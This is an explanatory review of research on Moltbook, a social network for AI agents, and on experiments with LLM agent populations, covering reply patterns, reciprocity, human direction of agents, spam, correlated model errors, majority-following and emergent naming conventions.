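An owner sets up an agent in OpenClaw and describes its personality in a text file named SOUL.md. Moltbook supplies another file, SKILL.md, with instructions for using the site and some topics to post about. OpenClaw wakes the agent at regular intervals, a cycle called the heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent reads its feed, and the LLM decides whether to post, comment, vote or do nothing. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026), SKILL.md sets a minimum of four hours between visits, though Schlicht has said that agents check the site about every 30 minutes. An agent can also respond immediately when another agent mentions it.

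Agents post in topic communities called submolts, such as m/gaming. Other agents vote on a post and comment on it or on one another's comments, so each discussion forms a tree with the post at its root. The feed can rank posts by votes, as on Reddit.

Since buying the site, Meta has brought Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr into its AI research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on terms it did not disclose (Cyprus Mail, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, 2026). Meta said the deal would open new ways for agents to work for people and businesses (Sobhan, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, 2026).

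Moltbook is still running, but it is much quieter than at its launch. Garcia's team collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents, from late January to 6 October 2026. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen more than tenfold. By October the site had roughly 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining in each day.

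### Fading attention and missing upvotes

Attention on Moltbook fades much as it does among people. For posts of each age t, Garcia's team measured the average growth in comments over the previous half-hour:

growth(t) = average of [comments(t) / comments(t − 30 minutes)] − 1

The percentage growth in a post's comments falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the post's age. An earlier study of Twitter found a similar decline. If one-hour-old posts gain 20% more comments in half an hour, ten-hour-old posts gain about 2%. The curve that best fits Moltbook is slightly steeper, with an exponent of −1.23 instead of −1, and would put growth at ten hours at about 1.2%. The pattern was similar for posts from seven different months.

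The number of comments per post on Moltbook has a heavy-tailed distribution, as on Reddit, but very large discussions are somewhat rarer. The tail exponent is 2.22 on Moltbook and 1.7–1.9 on Reddit. With an exponent of 2.22, about 43% of posts with at least 100 comments would have at least 200, compared with 57% at 1.8.

These similarities reveal little about how agents choose what to read or answer. If a feed favours new posts, a post will get fewer comments as it ages, whether its readers are people or agents. Simple copying can also produce heavy tails. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of agents that used a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. A model with one adjustable parameter, in which agents only copy what they see, reproduced the heavy-tailed distribution of agents per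 page.

Upvotes differ more clearly from the human pattern. On Reddit, discussions with ten times as many comments have roughly ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, average upvotes grow with the number of comments to the power 0.79, so discussions with ten times as many comments have only about six times as many upvotes.

Garcia's team tested four explanations for this gap and rejected them all. Downvotes make up only 0.31% of votes, and large discussions do not attract a greater share of them. Upvotes and comments taper off at about the same time, with posts receiving about 99% of their three-day upvotes and 98% of their three-day comments within a day. Neither the author's popularity nor the amount of disagreement in the comments explained the gap. The tests did not cover the possibility that some agents comment repeatedly in large discussions but can vote only once.

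### Why a matching curve can mislead

Researchers describe a discussion tree by its depth (the length of its longest chain of replies) and its width (the largest number of comments at any one level). To compare discussions of different sizes, they divide both by the square root of the number of comments. On Reddit and Twitter, the adjusted measures are roughly inversely proportional. The relation is almost the same on Moltbook, where the exponent is −0.97 (exact inverse proportion would give −1).

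This relation is a known sign of a critical branching process, in which each comment attracts one reply on average. In such a process, typical depth and width both grow with √n, and threads of the same size range from deep and narrow to shallow and wide. But Garcia's team measured growth directly and found that the depth of Moltbook's threads hardly increased with size (as n to the power 0.1), while their width grew slightly faster than the number of comments (as n to the power 1.1).

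Four invented threads show how both kinds of growth can produce the same curve:

| Thread | n | d | w | d/√n | w/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching process, deep | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Branching process, wide | 100 | 10 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Moltbook-style, small | 25 | 3 | 20 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Moltbook-style, large | 100 | 3 | 80 | 0.3 | 8.0 |

Within each pair, adjusted depth halves as adjusted width doubles. The two branching threads are the same size but have different shapes. The two Moltbook-style threads are equally deep, and the larger one has a lower adjusted depth only because its n is larger. A researcher who saw only the adjusted measures might conclude that agents hold conversations the way people do.

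The match is also partly arithmetic. A thread with d levels and at most w comments on each level can contain at most d × w comments, so a thread that is narrow for its size must be deep, no matter who writes it.

The median depth of Moltbook discussions with at least 25 comments is three, and few go deeper than seven. These figures exclude posts with 100 or more comments, because their comment trees may be incomplete. Such posts are only 0.49% of the total but hold about 62% of the comments, and their discussions could have a different shape.

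### Quick replies, but not many

Most comments on Moltbook go unanswered. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) examined 223,316 comments from the site's first week and found that 9.6% received a direct reply, compared with 36.2% in a sample from six technology forums on Reddit, collected over some of the same days. When a Moltbook comment did get a reply, the median wait was 4.55 seconds.

An agent that visits every four hours would take about two hours on average to notice a new comment, so the quick replies probably come from agents responding to mentions, or from scripts that watch the site continuously. These replies are concentrated in social and casual submolts, which supplied 85% of the comments and had a median wait of 4.5 seconds for a reply. In technical submolts, the median wait was 104 seconds, and only 1.7% of comments received a reply.

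Eziz found no clear four-hour rhythm in the site's total activity, but that doesn't rule out heartbeats. If 1,000 agents each wake every four hours but start at different times, their combined activity is steady.

Two-way exchanges are rarer still. Ning Li reports a reciprocity of 1.09% and Eziz reports 0.998%, but the two figures measure different things. Li counted links from each agent to the agents whose posts it commented on. Of 68,207 links, 742 were reciprocated, forming 371 pairs. Eziz counted pairs of agents, and in 1,621 of 162,430 pairs each agent had replied to the other. The table converts both results to both measures.

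| | Share of links that run both ways | Share of pairs linked both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Ning Li | 1.09% | 0.55% |
| Eziz | 1.98% | 1.00% |

On the same measure, Eziz's figure is almost twice Li's. One reason may be that Li counted only comments on posts, so only Eziz counts an exchange when an agent answers a comment beneath its own post. But Eziz misses exchanges across different threads. Li's data also contain only 11.6% of the comments agents wrote in the site's first two weeks, so many return comments may be missing and the true figure could be higher.

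### Which human network makes a fair comparison

Ning Li says reciprocity is 23 times lower on Moltbook than on typical human social networks, where 20–30% of links run both ways. Li takes this range from a paper on group size in primates and a study of several online social networks. Links in the latter were usually entries on friend or follower lists, which last until someone removes them. A single comment on a stranger's post is a much weaker tie, and people on forums often don't return it either.

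*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) uses human baselines that include 403 conference attendees who wore proximity sensors, people who emailed each other at the energy company Enron, and physicists who wrote papers together. These baselines can be used to compare how people form groups in different settings, but co-authorship can't serve as a baseline for reciprocity because two co-authors are by definition linked in both directions.

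*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro et al., 2026) compares Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, starting when Reddit had just allowed users to create their own communities. This is the fairest comparison so far because the two forums had the same design and were at the same stage of growth. About 41% of the Reddit users in the sample wrote at least one comment, but only 25% of the Moltbook agents did, and the rest only published posts.

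Di Ciocco and colleagues also compared triads, groups of three users connected by comments, on Moltbook and Reddit. Two-way exchanges and chains, in which A comments on B and B on C, made up a larger share of triads on Reddit. The only pattern with a larger share on Moltbook was one user commenting on two others who don't respond. This supports the finding of low reciprocity without relying on friend lists, although the web and its users have changed a great deal since 2008.

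A few spammers could account for much of that one-to-many pattern. An account that comments on posts by k agents creates k(k − 1)/2 such triads if those agents don't link back to it or to each other, so a single account commenting on posts by 10,000 such agents creates almost 50 million. The dataset contains 17.7 million comments, so it evidently includes many of the floods of spam that Garcia's team removed from its own dataset. If the spammers' accounts remained in the network, the triads reflect their behavior more than the typical agent's.

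Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, avoid some of these problems by using a different baseline. They compared the site's early network of 17,417 agents with randomly rewired versions in which every agent kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. This comparison shows whether a pattern arises only because some agents are more active than others. Nearly all kinds of connected triad, including those with two-way links, were rarer in the actual network than in the rewired ones.

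Yet clustering, the share of connected threesomes in which all three agents are linked to each other, was higher than in the rewired networks and in nearly all the human networks Hou and Ji considered. Both results can be true if agents form few triangles but even fewer threesomes with only two links. The results are also hard to compare directly because the triad counts come from a random sample of 5,000 agents.

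The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Hou and Ji call this extreme inequality, but it is not obviously greater than on a human forum. On Voat's technology forum, the best-connected 1% of users had about a fifth of all connections. Upvotes on Moltbook are much more concentrated. Ning Li cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 posts that found a Gini coefficient of 0.979 for upvotes. A coefficient of 0 means every post has the same number of upvotes, and a value near 1 means a tiny share of posts has almost all of them.

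### Whether agents influence one another

Agents seem to learn little from posts they read but never answer. Such learning should gradually change their writing, but Li and colleagues found that Moltbook's agents hardly adapt to those they interact with. In *MoltNet*, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they showed little emotional reciprocity and took little part in dialogue. The agents' behaviour also matched their declared personas only weakly, so an owner's description of an agent may be a poor guide to what it posts.

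Moltbook is organised around shared interests less than Reddit is. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped communities that shared many commenters, then measured how similar their posts were in meaning. On Reddit the average similarity was 0.609, compared with 0.344 when the researchers shuffled the communities at random. On Moltbook it was 0.426, only a little above the shuffled figure of 0.347. Posts in a submolt also matched its name less and less over the six months, while on Reddit the match stayed fairly steady.

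Research covering about 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, an AI-only network older than Moltbook, found that similar agents tend to cluster. This doesn't necessarily mean that they influence one another, because agents may choose similar accounts from the start, or the site may show them such accounts. The contrast with Moltbook is loose, since the Reddit comparison measured the similarity of communities, not individual agents. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that AI agents in general sort themselves as weakly as those on Moltbook.

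### 1.5 million accounts and 17,000 owners

In early February 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone, which let outsiders post as any agent. The data showed that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook could not check whether an agent acted autonomously, and owners could register accounts in bulk with a script.

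The average of 88 agents per owner includes all registered accounts, but only about 12% of them posted or commented in Garcia's data. Ning Li identified 18,651 owners in a dataset with 55,932 active agents, which suggests about three active agents per owner. Most of the other registered accounts may have been empty.

Even when an agent's owner is known, it can be unclear who wrote its posts. An owner might write a personality file once and never return, suggest a topic every morning, or dictate each post word for word, and the posts can look the same in all three cases. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that it is difficult to tell from public records alone how far agents act on their own decisions. Those records also don't show whether agents have stable goals that differ from one another. Garcia's team replies that the volume of activity makes it implausible that people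 directed every interaction. The volume is good evidence that people did not type everything, but a short script can also produce millions of comments without an LLM deciding anything.

### Using the timing of posts to detect people

Ning Li tried to separate human direction from autonomous activity by looking at when agents post. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the time between posts:

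coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

If an agent's intervals are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the mean is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 0.16. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents that had posted often enough to classify, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as in between. The other 82% of agents had posted too rarely.

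An agent can post at irregular times without a person's involvement, because the LLM decides at each heartbeat whether to post. If it posts on a random share p of its visits, the coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its visits would score 0.71 and fall into the ambiguous group, even if its owner never intervened. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits.

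A long interruption raises the coefficient much further, and Moltbook went offline for about two days in this period. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for two days, misses 44 hours while the site is down, then posts every four hours for another two days. Its intervals have a mean of 5.6 hours and a standard deviation of 7.8 hours, which gives a coefficient of 1.4. The method would class this agent as human-influenced, despite its regular schedule. Li describes removing intervals of less than a second but not the gap caused by the shutdown. That gap may be one reason why three-day windows after the restart gave much higher autonomous shares, of 39–48%.

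Regular timing does not prove autonomy either, since an owner can schedule prompts or run a simple script. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. An agent that wakes every four hours, or six times a day, would have to post about twice per visit to reach that number, which would make its intervals uneven. Many of these agents must therefore have followed some other schedule.

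Li had no set of agents whose owners' involvement was already known, so could not measure how often the method is wrong. Promotional language and the type of owner account might also reveal human direction, but neither was significantly associated with timing.

### The shutdown as a test

Ning Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and cancelled every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human direction returned first, as expected if people were actively using them.

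Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, which weakens the test. The first agents to return would belong to owners who were watching the site closely, and those owners might still let their agents run by themselves. The paper also contradicts itself about reconnection, because elsewhere it attributes the high autonomous share after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents, which it says needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did.

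The dates of the shutdown are also doubtful. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February (UTC), are about 68 hours apart. Other researchers' data show activity between those times. Hou and Ji downloaded posts from the site at 13:00 UTC on 2 February, and Eziz's archive has a continuous stream of comments from early that morning. If Moltbook came back earlier than Li assumed, the agents posting in those "first six hours" were not the first to return.

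Li used the same classification to trace six subjects that had drawn press attention, including machine consciousness, hostility to humans and Crustafarianism, a mock religion about crustaceans. None started with an agent classed as autonomous. But Li could classify only four of the six agents that started them, and if 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

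Li also points out that these subjects became less common after the restart, with posts hostile to humans falling from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. People may have been needed to keep the subject going, but owners may also have failed to reconnect those agents, or the fashion may have passed. Li cites firmer evidence from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. People clearly staged some of the most famous posts, but the timing method does not show how much of the site they directed.

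### Spam, suggested topics and shared defaults

A few accounts can produce much of the activity recorded on Moltbook. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February, which made up 32% of the comments Ning Li collected in the early period. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so one operator was probably running the accounts.

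Over the longer period, Garcia's team found 33,578 posts flooded with spam. These made up 0.8% of all posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of the total. The researchers excluded a post if fewer than half of its comments were unique, or if it had fewer than one distinct commenter for every five comments. Some spam probably remains, because an operator can vary the wording and spread comments over many posts. Li's four accounts in fact wrote more varied comments than ordinary agents did.

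Agents that aren't obvious spammers also post duplicate text. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found substantial repetition and use of templates in the site's text, and Ning Li cites an early analysis in which about a third of messages were copies of popular templates. A phrase that thousands of agents repeat may have spread from agent to agent, or they may all have received it from the same source.

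Moltbook's instructions to agents, in SKILL.md, included suggestions to share something they had helped their "human" with, ask for advice on a tricky problem or start a discussion about life as an agent. Journalists noticed how often agents wrote about "my human", and about 17% of posts before the shutdown used the phrase. Li attributes the phrase to the file, so its popularity is weak evidence that agents developed a shared way of talking about their owners.

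Only 2.5% of posts clearly followed one of the suggested topics, but they averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for other posts. Because the feed can rank posts by votes, the suggestions may have influenced what agents saw more than what they wrote.

Default settings also affect where agents gather. Every new agent joins the same five submolts, including m/general and m/introductions, so their size reflects a choice by the site's designers. Garcia's team excluded these five when measuring how unequal community sizes are. Researchers cannot remove the influence of SKILL.md or OpenClaw in the same way, because nearly every agent on the site uses both.

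## Why populations of AI agents differ from populations of people

On Moltbook, researchers struggle to separate the effects of the LLMs from those of the site's software and the owners' instructions. In a controlled experiment, they choose all three and can change one at a time. Such experiments have identified several reasons why a crowd of AI agents may behave differently from a human crowd. Most of these experiments give the agents no persona, so judging whether playing a person would hide the difference often requires some inference.

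### A thousand copies can count as ten

A thousand people deciding whether to trust an online seller draw on different experiences. If a thousand agents running on the same LLM make that decision, they may all misread the same detail on the seller's page, which would make their average judgement less reliable than you would expect from a group that size.

A formula from survey statistics measures the loss. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it from the variance of an average. Suppose that N agents each answer yes or no, that each answer has variance v, and that any two answers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average answer is:

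variance = [N × v + N(N − 1) × ρv] / N² = v × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The first term in the brackets comes from the agents themselves and the second from the pairs they form. With M independent agents, the variance would be v/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would produce an equally steady average:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 agents and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective number of agents is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. If agents answer yes half the time in the long run, the share of yes answers from 1,000 independent agents would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points. With the correlation, it would typically be off by 16 points. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

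| Correlation | Effective number, 10 agents | Effective number, 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Human crowds also make correlated errors, but to a lesser degree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors typically had correlations of 0.1–0.3. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, so asking all three was little better than asking one. The humans answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, and GPT-4o is no longer a current model.

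More recent tests also find high correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had LLMs judge which of two responses was better. The errors of six leading models had a correlation of 0.44, so the six provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did not reduce the correlation, which was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a less accurate one whose weights anyone can download reduced it to 0.07. The experiment does not identify the cause. Some of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong, in which case accurate judges would be marked wrong on the same questions.

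A majority vote does not correct errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

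Agents' answers can be correlated even if the agents never communicate, because some questions are hard for all of them. *PACE* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much correlation communication adds. Researchers run the same debate several times and count how often two agents from the same run are both right, then how often two agents from different runs are. Any excess in the same-run rate comes from communication.

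The ceiling of ten also depends on the correlation staying the same as the population grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures the correlation separately for communicating teams of 2 to 30 agents and models it as a power of team size. If the correlation fell from 0.1 among ten agents to 0.01 among a thousand, for example, the thousand would count as 91 independent agents.

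Giving agents different personas probably makes their tastes less correlated, since a simulated teenager and a simulated pensioner should like different songs. There is less reason to expect personas to correct a factual mistake that most models share, such as one about Colombian law.

### Whether the model or the persona draws more replies

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, tested how much a persona changes an agent. They ran 214 small social networks, each with two, three or four LLMs running its agents. Each persona came from a real Moltbook agent and consisted of a name, a biography and up to five earlier posts. The researchers rotated the models so that the same persona ran on different models in different runs. They also stopped any model's agents from posting much more than their share, because otherwise a model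 could attract more replies just by posting more.

Posts by agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it. Its agents received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. Mistral's Magistral Small had the opposite effect. The same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post when run on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when run on Magistral Small.

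The table gives the share of the variation in comments per post that the agent's model and persona each explained.

| Models in the network | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

In the four-model runs, personas did not help predict comments in data the researchers had held back, but the model behind each agent still explained 32% of the variation.

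Roytburg and Ippolito suggest that the model's influence grows with the number of models, but the mix of models also changed, which may account for some of the increase. The most and least popular models appeared together in only one of the ten possible pairs and three of the ten possible trios, but in every four-model run. The personas were also all Moltbook agents, which may differ less from one another than people do.

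A program could identify an agent's model from its wording 92% of the time and its persona 33% of the time. Both rates are well above chance. Guessing among the five models would be right about 20% of the time, and 33% is 14 times the success rate of guessing among the personas. Both the model and the persona evidently affected the writing, but the persona did not hide which model had produced it.

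Personas can still make a population look human in other respects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) studied the first 28 days of Chirper.ai, when most of its bots ran on GPT-3.5 and played characters that users had written. Among 33,299 bots, communities formed around shared languages, and the English-speaking bots also grouped by what they posted about. The characters gave otherwise nearly identical bots differences to group by. The design of the feed may also have helped, because each bot saw posts chosen partly from the accounts it followed and the searches it had made.

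A simulation that runs every bot on the same model cannot detect the effect that Roytburg and Ippolito found, because it has no second model to compare. Their models had only 20 to 32 billion parameters, and the ranking could differ among the leading models of late 2026. The market that Anthropic ran for its employees used larger models and gives the finding some support. The choice of model affected prices there too, while instructions about bargaining style did not.

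### Agreeing on a meaningless choice

People often go along with a majority, and so do LLMs. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how strongly LLMs do this when neither option is better. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

Each agent started with one of two arbitrary labels, such as "k" and "z". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current labels, and prompted it to choose which label to support. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. The researchers avoided labels such as "yes" and "no" because LLMs strongly prefer "yes", and they repeatedly swapped the labels at random to cancel out smaller preferences.

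Let m be the lead of the first option, from −1 when everyone supports the second to 1 when everyone supports the first. A 60–40 split gives an m of 0.2. The probability that an agent chose the first option was close to:

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia call β the majority force. When β is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and when β is high, it nearly always joins the majority. The curve fitted all of the ten models in the preprint except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

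An agent that chooses the first option with probability P adds 2P − 1 to the lead on average, which equals tanh(βm). The lead stops changing when this matches the existing lead:

m = tanh(βm)

If β is below 1, the only solution is m = 0. With a β of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16, then 0.13, and eventually disappears. With a β of 1.5, the same lead grows to 0.29, then 0.41, and settles at about 0.86, which is a 93–7 split.

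Unanimity requires a stronger force (a higher β), because an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β) when everyone else agrees. In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters falls below one only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so above a critical size the group practically never reached agreement. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though the GPT-4 Turbo result at 1,000 comes from a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

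The claim that AI agents exceed "human scale" rests on Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships one person can maintain. The preprint puts it at about 200, while AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, gives 150–200. But no human group did the same task. Two hundred people who could see everyone's choice between "k" and "z" might agree quickly without knowing each other. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the experiment had found one basic ingredient of cooperation but did not show that agents could yet handle complicated joint work.

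More capable models generally followed the majority more strongly. This seems to conflict with the earlier music experiment, in which reasoning models copied the crowd less than other models. The tasks may explain the difference, because an agent choosing between meaningless labels loses nothing by joining the majority, whereas song lyrics give it a basis for its own choice. This makes it hard to predict how the models of late 2026, all newer than those De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested, would behave in either case.

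Giving bots personas does not seem to remove the tendency. The bots in the music experiment had personas and still followed popularity counts much more closely than people did.

### When agents see only their own contacts

Users of a social network see the choices of the accounts they follow, not everyone's. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether a single majority-following rule still works under this condition. They placed 1,000 agents in artificial networks and had some share a political post. The software told each of the others how many of its contacts had shared the post, then asked whether it would too.

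The proportion of an agent's contacts who had shared a post was not enough to predict whether the agent would share it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, even though the proportion was the same.

A post's content affected sharing most when agents had few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared the statement that everybody should have the right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time. Agents in the same situation shared each of the other three posts, two about migration and one about defunding the police, at most 23% of the time.

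Baumann and Starnini then measured the response separately for each number of contacts. With these measurements, they could predict fairly accurately how far a post would spread through the full network of LLM agents. When they instead averaged over the numbers of contacts, they overestimated how easily three of the four posts would take off.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) gives a general reason why such shortcuts fail. One average agent can stand in for the whole population if all agents react to the same information, such as a site-wide trending list, and the error shrinks as the population grows. But if each agent reacts to its own neighbourhood, averaging discards the local differences that drive agents' behaviour, and the error may not shrink.

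The effect appeared even though Baumann and Starnini prompted the agents to play a simple human role, that of a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They tested only Mistral 7B, a small model, and did not compare it with people. People may also find it more persuasive when 20 of their contacts share something than when two do, whatever the proportion.

### Conventions that no single agent prefers

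Some conventions are arbitrary but useful, such as which hand to offer in a handshake. Researchers use the naming game to study how these conventions arise. Players meet in pairs and try to say the same word, and groups of people can settle on a shared word without a leader.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied groups of 24 LLM agents playing a matching game. At each step, two random agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, groups agreed on a letter by the time each agent had played about 30 times, while groups running on the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

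The agents resembled people in this respect but differed in which letters won. Every letter was equally useful, but some won far more often than others, even in groups whose agents showed no preference on their first move.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in games with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents at first chose each letter about half the time. They nearly always repeated their letter after a match and usually switched after a mismatch. They began to favor M once they had two failures to remember. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the letters reversed chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent without a history would have missed this imbalance, which grew as agents played one another.

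The researchers also added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. For LLMs it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. The 2% figure comes from a group of 48, so one such agent was enough. That group was larger than the others and its agents remembered only three interactions, so the model may not be the only reason for the low threshold.

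Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may simply have been trained on text about such games. They gave 14 LLMs a description of the rules. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful word as the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge. They also argue that the software made agreement trivial, because agents narrowed their vocabulary to the last word that had worked.

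In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the LLMs described a two-player game. If every pair in a large group stuck to its first successful word, different pairs would keep different words and the group would never agree. The advice to repeat a successful word also wouldn't explain why a committed minority can overturn a convention.

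Their reply is most persuasive about the bias. An agent can't infer whether players will converge on Q or M just from having learned that they converge. The reply is less persuasive about convergence itself, since an agent could use what it learned in training and still adapt to each new partner. The origin of the behaviour may not matter much for predicting AI agents, because other agents built on the same LLM were trained on the same texts. It matters more to anyone who wants to treat the result as a discovery about human conventions.

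*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a 2026 follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, used pairs of socially meaningful words. Each agent kept its last five interactions in memory, whether or not they had succeeded, so agreement did not depend on deleting failed words. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Llama 3.1 agents, for example, individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups running on different models could also disagree. Qwen and Phi groups chose "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his", although single agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preference.

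None of these agents had personas. Different personas might give agents different starting preferences, but the bias in the two-letter game arose from how the model reacted to its history, and a persona would not necessarily change that. Outcomes varied so much between the models, which date from 2023 to early 2025, that they give little basis for guessing which words a current model's agents would settle on.

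### Memory and drift in long conversations

When two copies of a model talk, each reads messages like those it would probably write itself, so a favourite phrase or topic can become more frequent as the conversation continues. People also pick up each other's phrases, but two people rarely start with identical habits.

Mixing models does not necessarily prevent this. Roytburg and Ippolito describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026) in which networks of different LLMs exchanged messages, and the content became less varied over time.

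Memory affects how such habits develop. In the two-letter naming game, the bias appeared only at the third interaction, once agents had a history to react to, so agents without memory would not have developed it. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices and remembered the reasons they had heard. The groups still became biased, larger groups more strongly, so the effect is not limited to exchanges of single words.

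A longer memory could therefore help or hurt. It keeps the original task and earlier disagreements in view, but it also contains more repeated phrases that the model may copy. The bots in the Voat simulation saw at most three earlier contributions, and the wording of their comments was closest to that of the one immediately before. To separate the two effects, researchers could run the same conversation several times and vary only how much of it each agent sees.

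The effect of the underlying model can also weaken over time. In Roytburg and Ippolito's networks, agents running on Magistral commented on posts by agents running on gpt-oss-20b 72% more often than chance in the first quarter of the run and 50% more often in the last.

Those agents received a one-line reminder of their persona and a summary of their recent activity at every turn. Such reminders might slow the drift towards a model's default style, at least on the surface. Simulations of people also often repeat the persona in each prompt, which could hide a drift that would appear in agents without an assigned persona.

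### Why some mechanisms fail in larger populations

A village can punish a cheat through gossip, but in a city the cheat's next victim may never hear the story. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, try to predict such failures before anyone pays for a large simulation. For a single source of information, their basic formula is:

effect = share of decisions the information reaches × change in behaviour when it does

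Suppose that agents who hear bad reports about a partner become 50 percentage points less likely to give that partner money. If such reports reach agents before 75% of their decisions, the rate of giving falls by 37.5 points. If they reach agents before only 1.3% of decisions, it falls by less than one point, even though agents respond to the reports in the same way.

In one of Wu and Xiao's simulations, agents followed fixed rules and each victim told four others. Coverage fell from 75% to 1.3% as the population grew a hundredfold, but it stayed near 93% when a public record replaced gossip.

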